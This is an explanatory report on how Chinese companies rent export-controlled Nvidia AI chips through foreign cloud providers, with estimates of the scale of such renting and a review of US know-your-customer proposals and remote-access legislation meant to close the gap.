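# Renting controlled AI chips through the cloud: the gap in US export controls and the attempts to close it

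## Why Chinese firms could rent chips they could not buy, and how much they rent

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China because it worries that China would use them for military and surveillance purposes. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, which do the calculations behind large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions. The restrictions are in its Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set out what goods, software and technology need a license to leave the US or to move between or within other countries.

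For four years, these controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but mostly let them rent the same ones. A developer in Shanghai could rent computing from a data center in Malaysia or Norway and train a model over the internet on hardware that Nvidia could not legally ship to China. BIS did not act against such rentals until its rule of November 16, 2026.

Renting computing power is common. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of theirs from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Cloud providers own the machines and sell access to them in several forms. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents raw computing power and runs its own software on it. Platform as a service (PaaS) adds a managed environment, for example one for training models. Software as a service (SaaS) is a finished program used over the internet.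 Export lawyers call using a chip over a network without possessing it "remote access".

### What the chip controls cover

BIS controls advanced AI chips under classification number 3A090. Whether a chip falls under it depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Doing twice as many operations at half the precision therefore does not change a chip's TPP. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. BIS set the main threshold at 4,800 in October 2023. TPP can also be added up across chips. A 2025 rule that BIS later dropped included a national import cap of 790 million TPP, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates with roughly 50,000 H100s.

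The October 2023 revision fixed two weaknesses. The original controls had depended partly on how fast chips exchange data with one another, so Nvidia slowed that exchange, kept the chips' computing speed about the same, and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. Aqib Zakaria, in the first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s before BIS closed this gap. The revision also based the license requirement on where a company is headquartered, so a seller now needed a license to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, just as it did to supply the parent.

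*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) reports that by May 2026, US rules prohibited selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese customers. Sales of the older H200 needed approval, and licenses were reportedly capped at 75,000 chips per customer. There was no cap on renting either type of chip.

Access to the best chips matters most for training. A training run keeps thousands of chips working on one calculation for weeks, constantly exchanging intermediate results, so slow chips or slow links delay the whole run. Running a finished model (inference) can be split into many small jobs that weaker chips can handle. In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino thinks China may have plenty of computing power for inference but too little to train its next models.

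Chinese AI companies seem to be short of computing power. *A big lesson of my China visit*, published in Timothy Lee's newsletter Understanding AI after a tour of leading Chinese developers, reported that shortages are holding them back. The contracts described below also suggest a shortage, since companies with enough chips at home would have little reason to sign them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees. He argued in a podcast interview that China already has enough computing power for frontier AI and can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* takes issue with that interview.

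### Why renting was not an export

Under the EAR, an export occurs when a chip or a copy of a program leaves the country, or when a foreign national receives controlled technology. Renting a chip involves neither, because the chip stays in its rack while the customer sends in data and code and gets results back.

BIS applied this to cloud computing in a series of advisory opinions, its written answers to companies' questions, long before it controlled any AI chips. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarizes them. In 2009 BIS considered a customer who uses a provider's computers to create controlled technology and then downloads it. It decided that the customer is the exporter and "the provider of the computational capacity would not be." In 2011 it concluded that because the provider exports nothing, it needs no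 license for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data on its network. In 2014 it addressed software as a service (SaaS), deciding that letting people use a program in the cloud does not count as exporting the software as long as they do not download it.

Lawyers differ on how broadly these opinions apply. Latham & Watkins stresses that each one answered a particular set of facts and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), reads the 2009 opinion as finding that the EAR does not cover the supply of computing capacity at all, and notes that BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. On either reading, a data center needed no license to rent its machines to a Chinese customer.

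The result is easiest to see with a single rack of Blackwell chips:

- Nvidia ships the rack to a company in Shanghai. This is an export to China, and US rules prohibit it.
- The Shanghai company has the rack delivered to its own subsidiary in Singapore. The seller still needs a license, because the buyer's parent has its headquarters in China.
- A Norwegian operator buys the rack and rents all of it to that same Singapore subsidiary. The seller has exported to a Norwegian company, for which it needs no license, and the operator has exported nothing.

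The subsidiary can train the same model in the second case as in the third. Only ownership differs.

Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States, so that no chip crosses a border. TweakTown's *Loophole* recounts an early report by The Information that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia chips this way from the American company Oracle. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) guesses that Chinese companies prefer data centers in third countries, because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the US. He concedes that information on rentals there is scarce.

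Some limits applied before November 2026. US sanctions forbid most dealings with the people and companies they name, including providing them with cloud services. BIS also has end-use controls, which require a license when a supplier knows that an item will be used for a forbidden purpose. In a policy statement of May 13, 2025, BIS explained how these controls could apply to cloud services. A company may need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign IaaS provider if it knows that the provider will use them to train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, on behalf of a customer with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR). The statement gave the same warning about chips that a provider already has and about Americans who support such training.

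This was a weak limit on ordinary commercial rental. It depended on what the provider knew, and Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run. It also did not apply to a Chinese company training a chatbot.

BIS had a stronger tool: when a chip sale abroad needs a license, it can attach conditions, including limits on who may use the chips remotely. Tan points out that BIS had not historically set such limits. He suspects this was deliberate, because rentals earned money for American firms, let the US government see what Chinese developers were doing, and gave it something it could threaten to take away. He may be right, but the legal position was at least partly an accident, since the opinions behind it date from years when nobody at BIS had Chinese AI training in mind.

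### The known deals

ByteDance is probably the biggest renter. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described it as a top customer of both Oracle and Google. Its main site with Oracle is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A projection that draws on work by Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, put ByteDance and Oracle's largest cluster in Southeast Asia at perhaps the equivalent of 250,000 Nvidia B300s, a late Blackwell model, by the summer of 2026.

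The best-documented case is much smaller. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips to INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server builder in California. Aivres then sold 32 racks of 72 chips each, or 2,304 chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Aivres also found INF Tech as the customer, and Indosat bought the racks only after INF Tech had signed up to rent them. The racks were in Jakarta by October 2025. Neither INF Tech nor Indosat was on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, and lawyers told the Journal that the deal was legal. INF Tech said that it does no military research. But Inspur, which the US blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work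 on Chinese military supercomputers, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*.

One mid-sized rental in Jakarta could plausibly have produced a model that was competitive at the end of 2024. Tan says that 2,300 Blackwells are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one, which is fair for the largest American models but understates what a good Chinese laboratory can do. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, disclosed that the training run for its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of H800 time. That run would take 50 days on 2,304 H800s, or about three weeks on the same number of Blackwells, which are roughly two and a half times as fast. The conclusion allows for the computing power that a developer also spends on experiments and failed runs, and for Corvino's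 suspicion that DeepSeek understated its figure, which Corvino raises by half.

The case of Nscale, a British cloud company, shows how hard it can be to identify such customers. Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, compared the company's stock-market filings with reporting by the Financial Times. Nscale did not name its largest customer in its prospectus, but a $105 million loan agreement attached to an earlier draft listed a cloud contract with Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. and 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips at Glomfjord in Norway. The newspaper identified Spring as ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary and the source of nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 sales. According to Faisal (2026), in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*, the loan terms required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips and report suspicious configurations.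 Aivres was also a supplier to the Glomfjord site.

On December 1, 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nscale's leases with Chinese companies were worth about $3 billion. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) notes that the figure comes from unnamed sources. According to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026), Tencent, the company behind WeChat, plans to lease capacity in Indonesia with about 6,000 GB300 chips, while ByteDance's leases cover Norway and Iceland. ByteDance is already using both Nordic sites, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance* (2026). A year earlier, Tencent had made a larger deal, which Tan puts at $1.2 billion, for access to 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider.

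### How much China rents in total

Researchers add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, usually by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. This measure favors chips with fast arithmetic and ignores memory, which matters a good deal for inference.

King, writing in The Substrate in May 2026, sets lower and upper bounds on how much computing power Chinese firms rent. For the lower bound, she adds up the rentals that journalists and companies have disclosed, which come to about 670,000 H100-equivalents. For the upper bound, she starts from Epoch AI's estimate that chip designers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents between 2022 and the end of 2025. She subtracts sales to China and to companies that rent nothing out, which leaves 16 million, and then what American frontier laboratories use, which leaves 11 million.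 Sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers brings the figure to about 9 million.

The upper bound is the total that anyone could rent, so Chinese companies would reach it only by outbidding every other customer in the world. King thinks the true figure is likely near 670,000 if the reports are accurate. The reports could overstate the total because some deals concern capacity that a provider has yet to install, or understate it because small deals seldom make the news. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes a Malaysian investor who put $5 million into a fund that leases out Nvidia servers. The fund's manager lined up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of servers. It is unclear how many such funds exist.

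Zakaria gives each known cluster or group of data centers a range of possible sizes, adds a multiplier for undiscovered rentals, and runs a simulation that draws values from these ranges many thousands of times. The median estimate is 1.03 million H100-equivalents, within a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This method shows the uncertainty in the estimate, but it cannot make up for missing data, and the multiplier is a guess.

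Both totals also depend heavily on the least certain deals. The four rentals above with definite chip numbers (INF Tech's, ByteDance's at Glomfjord and Tencent's two) add up to only about 64,000 H100-equivalents, while the projected ByteDance cluster alone would have about 600,000. Zakaria calls the Johor site the biggest variable in his calculation.

He also doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because signals take time to travel between China and a distant data center. This seems mistaken, because the chips that must communicate quickly during training are in the same building, and a developer in Beijing can wait a fraction of a second for a progress report. Moving the training data is harder, and Huang and Lin found Chinese engineers flying it abroad in suitcases full of hard drives. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest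 language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

Zakaria puts all the computing power China can use, owned and rented, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Corvino's article reaches the same figure by estimating how many chips Chinese AI systems need for the work they do, and the two did not confer beforehand. (ChinaTalk later gave the range as 2.5 to 2.8 million.) The match is limited support for the figure, because Corvino's result depends heavily on a guess. He estimates that inference keeps 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock, raises this to 431,000 because deployed chips stand idle part of the time, and adds 128,000 for training. He then divides the sum by 20 percent, his guess at the share of China's whole stock that is at work at any moment. With 10 percent the answer would be 5.6 million, and with 30 percent 1.9 million. He also seems to count some idle time twice. Dividing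 only the chips actually running by 20 percent gives about 1.4 million. His method also cannot separate rented chips from owned ones, because it counts workloads.

### Renting, smuggling and the 60 and 80 percent claims

Smuggling differs from renting because it brings the chip itself into China, against US law, and no foreign company can then switch it off. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates from indictments, press investigations and the Chinese gray market that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The illegal trade may therefore be about as large as King's count of the legal one. The two can overlap. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarizes a report in The Information that DeepSeek used chips that intermediaries had installed in data centers abroad,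 put through inspection, and then dismantled and shipped to China. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, of something similar.

How important renting looks depends largely on whether smuggled chips are counted. King writes that rented chips could be raising China's computing power by over 60 percent, and that on ChinaTalk's estimate the increase would be at least 80 percent. Both percentages imply that China has 1.1 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents of its own. That is close to the roughly 1.2 million that Epoch AI's figures imply for legal imports and domestic production, excluding smuggled chips. Zakaria's total of 2.8 million would be the wrong base for these percentages because it already includes the million rented chips. Without them, his total is 1.82 million, made up of about 460,000 from legal imports, 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers and 452,000 from smugglers.

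| China's own computing power | H100-equivalents | Increase from renting 670,000 | Increase from renting 1.03 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips, implied by Epoch AI | 1.2 million | 56% | 85% |
| Legal imports and domestic chips, ChinaTalk | 1.36 million | 49% | 75% |
| The same plus smuggled chips, ChinaTalk | 1.82 million | 37% | 56% |

The last row is the better guide to what China can run, since a smuggled chip computes as well as any other while it works. By that measure, renting adds between a third and a little over a half, if the estimates of the rentals are about right. The cloud providers could say how much they rent, but when Zakaria asked the four large American ones what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, none would tell him.

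## Checking who rents: identity rules for cloud providers

When Egan and Heim wrote *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was using their advanced chips. They proposed extending know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which banks have followed for decades, to cloud providers. The rules would require providers to verify who their customers are, keep records and report certain cases.

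### Borrowing from the banks

Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only above a threshold of computing power. They suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, a run that cost an estimated $50 million, and adjusting the threshold as training methods improve. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out roughly how many operations a customer has run without looking at its code or data. Their systems would flag a customer at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold would have to pass the checks or lose access. Few customers would cross it unexpectedly, since an order of that size normally goes through a sales team.

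Above the threshold, the provider would identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). It would also ask what the computing power was for and watch for usage that did not fit the stated purpose. The government would write "high-risk" profiles, and providers would report customers who matched them. Warning signs might include owners in a country of concern, unclear funding, or large flows of data to or from such a country. The government could also order a provider to suspend a customer who broke the rules.

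Egan and Heim think this is more precise than controlling chips. Once a chip is in China, the US can't take it back or control how it is used, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster. A cloud provider can cut off a customer's access and knows how much computing power each customer uses. A government could permit small rentals, stop large ones, and adjust the threshold as circumstances change. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of the cloud because they expected American providers to lose business while China built its own capacity or rented elsewhere. They would have required a license only for large rentals to companies on the Entity List. This requirement would not have covered the Jakarta rental by INF Tech, which was not on the list.

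The argument holds for chips but is weaker for the models trained on them. A provider that cuts off a customer cannot recover a model the customer has already trained and downloaded. DeepSeek's V3 training run would take about three weeks on the Jakarta cluster, so a provider would have to notice a problem quickly for suspension to be of much use.

The banking precedent is also mixed. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Customers then learned to split cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. An AI developer could similarly spread a project over several accounts or providers. Providers could catch this by comparing customer records, but US antitrust law may restrict that. Splitting a large training run is harder than splitting cash, however,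 because the chips need fast connections to one another.

### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that all American cloud providers check their customers' identities. The proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), drew on two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on January 19, 2021, called for checks on foreign customers to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators arrived. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, added checks by foreign resellers and reports on foreign customers who train large AI models.

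Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Reuters that China was a particular focus, according to ITPro's *US proposes new 'know-your-customer' restrictions on cloud providers*. The legal purpose was still to prevent cyberattacks, which limited how the government could use the information.

The duties would have applied to any "US person" offering infrastructure as a service (IaaS), including American resellers and the foreign branches of American companies, but not their foreign subsidiaries. A foreign reseller, meaning a foreign company that rents capacity from an American provider and rents it out to others, would have had no direct duty to the Department. But the American provider could have kept it as a partner only if the reseller ran equivalent checks. If the reseller failed to do so and did not fix the problem, the provider would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

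Each provider would write its own customer identification program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it had to collect:

- the customer's name and address, and for a company the country under whose laws it was organized;
- the source of payment, an email address and a telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer used the account;
- the names of any beneficial owners, defined as individuals who held at least 25 percent of the company or had "substantial control" over it.

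The provider then had to verify this information well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was, using documents, other methods or both. It had to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. These requirements applied however much computing the customer rented, so a foreign student renting a small server would face the same basic procedure as ByteDance.

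The threshold was part of a separate duty to report AI training. A provider would have 15 days to report a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. It would have to report the customer's identity, the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

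The Department left the exact threshold for later, but Executive Order 14110 had set a provisional one of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's V3 run would have used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that threshold, even if every chip had worked at its peak 8-bit speed throughout. A Chinese developer could therefore have trained a model like V3 on American servers without triggering a report.

The proposal also let the Commerce Secretary impose two "special measures". The Secretary could prohibit or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person with a pattern of using American servers for cyberattacks, or for customers in a country where a significant number of people did so. The Secretary would have to consult six other departments and agencies. Providers would have at least 180 days before they had to act, and a measure would lapse after 365 days unless extended, so it might bind them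 for only about half a year.

Providers could apply for an exemption from the identity checks by showing they had a good program for detecting and stopping abuse. When judging a program, the Department would consider whether providers shared threat data with one another and cooperated voluntarily with investigators. No exemption covered the reports on AI training.

### One rental under the proposed rule

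Suppose that a Singapore company with a parent in Shanghai wants 25,000 Nvidia B200 chips for two months, to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It rents them from a Malaysian reseller, which rents them from an American cloud company. Under the proposal, the following would happen:

1. The reseller learns the Singapore company's name, address, source of payment and beneficial owners, and where it logs in from. The name of the parent company is not on the list of required information. Beneficial owners are individuals, and a large company may have no single person with a 25 percent stake. The reseller would probably still find the link to Shanghai through whoever has "substantial control", but the Department was itself asking for comments on what that meant.
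2. The American provider makes sure that the reseller has an identification program, and certifies this to the Department every year. The certification covers matters such as how many customers the reseller has and how many it could not verify. The names stay in the reseller's files, where investigators can ask for them.
3. The planned run is over the provisional threshold, so the reseller has 15 days to report it to the American provider, which must send the report to the Department within 30 days of the transaction. The Department now knows who the customer is and when the run will start and end. It can ask for more information.
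4. The customer trains its model.

The proposal did not make this rental illegal. The special measures required evidence of cyberattacks, and training a commercial model is not a cyberattack. The Department also could not block the rental by refusing an export license, because renting did not require one.

The checks could still have strengthened the existing end-use controls. Those controls depend on what a provider knows about a customer's purpose, and the proposal borrowed its definition of knowledge from the export rules. Under that definition, a provider that is aware something is highly likely counts as knowing it, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate effort not to find out. A provider with the Shanghai owners' details on file would find it harder to claim it did not know if the customer turned out to be working for the Chinese military.

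If a British or Japanese company owns the chips, however, the first three steps do not apply and the customer just trains its model. The proposal would therefore have missed the best-documented deals: INF Tech's in Jakarta, ByteDance's at Glomfjord and both of Tencent's. It might also have missed ByteDance's much larger arrangement with Oracle in Malaysia, if the provider was a Malaysian subsidiary of Oracle. When the Department first sought comments in 2021, companies asked it to exclude foreign subsidiaries, arguing that Executive Order 13984 did not cover them, and the Department agreed.

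Egan and Heim recognized that a purely American scheme could drive customers abroad. They suggested persuading allies to adopt the same checks, with an international body like the one that sets anti-money-laundering standards. As a last resort, the US could withhold chips from countries and companies that refused. In November 2026, BIS turned to its power over chip sales to scrutinize sales to third-party data centers abroad more closely, Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

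### Cost, privacy and lost business

The Department estimated that its proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the Department did not know how many companies the rule would affect. The low estimate starts from about 25 cloud providers. The high estimate adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though the Department conceded that most of them probably do not resell cloud services.

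Both figures are also based on very few customers. The Department assumed that each new foreign account would take about 20 minutes of a manager's time, at a cost of $39, and that each provider would open between 100 and 1,000 such accounts a year. A cloud company that opened a million would spend $39 million at that rate, although automated checks should be cheaper. Egan and Heim's version would cost less because it would apply to only a handful of customers. They had reason to worry about expense, because American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022.

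Privacy is a harder problem for a rule that covers everyone. A provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking, so the Department wanted providers to collect basic information from Americans too. Providers would not have to verify that information once they had established that the customer and all its owners were American. The Department dropped a plan to collect national identification numbers after complaints that verifying them would be too burdensome. It also said it had tried to make the proposal compatible with European and Californian privacy law.

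The reports on AI training raise a different privacy question, because a provider would have to recognize a training run. Egan and Heim would rely on information the provider already has, such as chip-hours, the type of cluster and how its chips are connected. These are useful clues, but running a finished model for many users can also occupy a large cluster. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Egan and Heim concede that a customer's stated purpose can be hard to verify.

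The Department received 21 comments in 2021, and most of the commenters expected the requirements to be a burden. Some doubted that identity checks would work, because capable hackers would get around them. Others warned that the threat of special measures would drive customers to foreign clouds. The Department responded to the concern about burden by letting providers design their own checks and apply for exemptions. It also promised to weigh the harm to American companies before imposing a special measure. That promise addressed the concern about lost business only partly at best, since customers who want privacy may leave because of the identity checks themselves.

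The 2024 proposal drew similar criticism. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, shared the aim of keeping hackers off American servers, but its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, were more favorable. Their *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* called the identity checks an important step despite their limitations, but they wanted BIS to hold off on requiring reports on AI training until allies had adopted complementary rules. That order seems right, because a foreign developer who objects to reporting a training run can rent from a provider that does not have to report it, and a large customer has more reason to do so than a small one.

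### What became of the proposal

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. This removed both the basis for the reports on AI training and the explicit instruction to impose checks on foreign resellers, the parts most relevant to Chinese AI developers. The Department could still have finished the basic identity checks under Executive Order 13984, a separate order. The White House's *Message to the Congress on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation* (2025) had cited that order four days before the revocation as part of the continuing emergency over cyberattacks.

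The Department does not appear to have finalized the 2024 proposal, which seems to be dormant as of late 2026. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in a database of federal regulations, lists no final rule for it. A January 2026 draft bill from Congressman Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, also suggests that no rule is in force. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would have ordered the Department to make American IaaS providers check their customers' identities within 180 days of becoming law, which would have made little sense if such checks were already required.

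Gottheimer's draft was stricter than the proposal in one respect. It would have required providers to report any customer associated with a "specified foreign entity" (a term from the tax code) to the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency, regardless of the size of the rental. Commerce would have had to cut off such a customer, but again only if it found that the customer was using the service for cyberattacks.

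### The Cloud Security Act

Gottheimer then moved to a voluntary approach, announcing the Cloud Security Act on June 26, 2026, with John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China. The bill would let cloud providers tell the Commerce Department when they suspect that customers associated with American adversaries are misusing their services. Current law generally forbids providers to give customers' content or records to the government, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026), so a company that reports a suspicion takes a legal risk.

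The bill's two sponsors described it differently. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar said that it "will require" providers to protect their products by verifying users' identities, which sounds more like Gottheimer's January draft. The official title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) fits Gottheimer's account, since it mentions only "exceptions for notifications" to the government.

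The obstacle that the bill addresses might also affect a mandatory scheme. The reports in the 2024 proposal would have contained customers' names, payment details and internet addresses. If Gottheimer is right about current law, the Department might have struggled to require those reports by regulation alone.

But allowing providers to report is weaker than requiring them to. A provider that has never checked who owns its customer has little to report, and one that has checked may stay silent to keep the business. An American company that depended on one customer as heavily as Nscale did on ByteDance would have to risk its main source of income to report voluntarily. Banks largely ignored even a legal duty to report until regulators began penalizing them.

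If reporting is mandatory, providers afraid of penalties may send the government far more reports than it can read. A high threshold like Egan and Heim's would limit this because few customers train models at that scale. A voluntary scheme also leaves each provider to decide what counts as misuse. When Gottheimer introduced the bill, a Chinese company that rented Blackwell chips to train a chatbot was generally not breaking US law.

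## Giving the regulator power over remote access: the bills in Congress

A cloud provider can learn from an identity check that its customer is an AI laboratory in Shanghai, but it can still go ahead with the rental if the rental is legal. To stop such a rental or set conditions on it, BIS needs the power to require a license. Members of Congress have been trying since 2023 to pass a law giving it that power.

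### Why the sponsors wanted a statute

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the government control exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another), transfers within a foreign country and certain activities of Americans. It does not mention remote access, and in its advisory opinions BIS had not treated renting out computing power as an export.

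Supporters of a new law differ on how much power BIS already had. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model on rented chips (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) claimed only that the Act does not explicitly authorize BIS to regulate remote access. The weaker claim is easier to defend, since BIS restricted remote access in November 2026 without a new statute (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). A statute would still help, because without one a company that challenged BIS in court could quote the agency's own opinions against it.

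The House and Senate bills, both called the Remote Access Security Act, define "remote access" and add the term beside "export" and "transfer" throughout the 2018 Act, including in its sections on licensing and penalties. Providing remote access without a required license would become an offense, as exporting without one already is.

Neither bill by itself requires a license for anything. BIS would first have to write regulations that set out which items need a license and how it will judge applications, as Latham & Watkins explains. Neither bill requires American providers to run KYC checks either, though BIS could add that requirement by regulation. FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026), which announces a letter from more than 20 experts and advocates, nonetheless describes the legislation as requiring these checks.

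### From the first bills to the defense bill

The CLOUD AI Act, a House bill from 2023, would have barred Americans from supporting the remote use of controlled chips by companies in China, but it never came to a vote. On September 9, 2024, the House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* (2024), the first version of the current legislation. It covered remote access by any foreign person, but only to items on BIS's control list. Its examples of risky use included quantum computers and hacking tools. The Senate did not act on it.

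Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, tried again in April 2025 with H.R. 2683. His first draft, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act*, was very broad because it required no finding of risk and let the Commerce Secretary add "any other form of access" by regulation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51 to 0. The version that reached the floor required a finding of risk and no longer included the catch-all. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and nobody spoke against it in the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

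McCormick and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the Senate version, S. 3519, in December 2025. It went to the Banking Committee, and the Senate does not appear to have voted on it since. In June 2026 supporters tried to attach the measure to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Lawler submitted the House text as an amendment to that bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) and added a requirement that the Pentagon report each year on how China's military cyber force uses AI and American chips.

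By July, lawmakers were moving three other China measures into the defense bill over Beijing's objections (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, now seems to include a version of the remote access legislation. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on December 4 that the act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and includes language, backed by McCormick, that targets remote access to chips in overseas data centers. The day before, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to add the act to the defense bill. Congress had not yet released the text. McCormick's support suggests that the remote access language follows the Senate's definitions, but negotiators may have changed them.

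A separate package of four Senate bills, which Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced in August 2026, does not regulate remote access, judging by the description in IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). The bills would:

- require annual reports on China's AI capabilities, including its computing capacity and its attempts to evade export controls;
- double the time limit for bringing export control cases, to ten years;
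- have BIS review whether American affiliates of blacklisted companies can get products that their parents cannot;
- let BIS hire up to 25 outside specialists.

The longer time limit and the specialists could help BIS enforce a rental rule, but they would not give it the power to make one.

### How the two texts differ

The *Remote Access Security Act* that the House passed in January is much broader than the Senate's 2025 bill of the same name.

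| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Where the user is | Anywhere except where the item is | The same, but only outside the US |
| Services | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) only |
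| Risk finding | Use "could pose a serious risk" | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| Expiry | None | After ten years |

The Commerce Control List covers items that BIS has described and numbered, such as advanced AI chips under 3A090. US export jurisdiction is much broader and covers everything in the United States, American products anywhere, and some foreign products made with American technology. Under either text, BIS could therefore regulate a Norwegian company that rents out Nvidia chips in Norway. The identity checks proposed in 2024 could not cover such a company.

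The Senate text covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so it would cover a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance but probably not a start-up that moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore. The House text has no such gap, but it covers foreign persons from any country, including Canada. Some members may not have realized this. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill concerned "foreign persons of concern" from the four countries, a limit found only in the Senate text.

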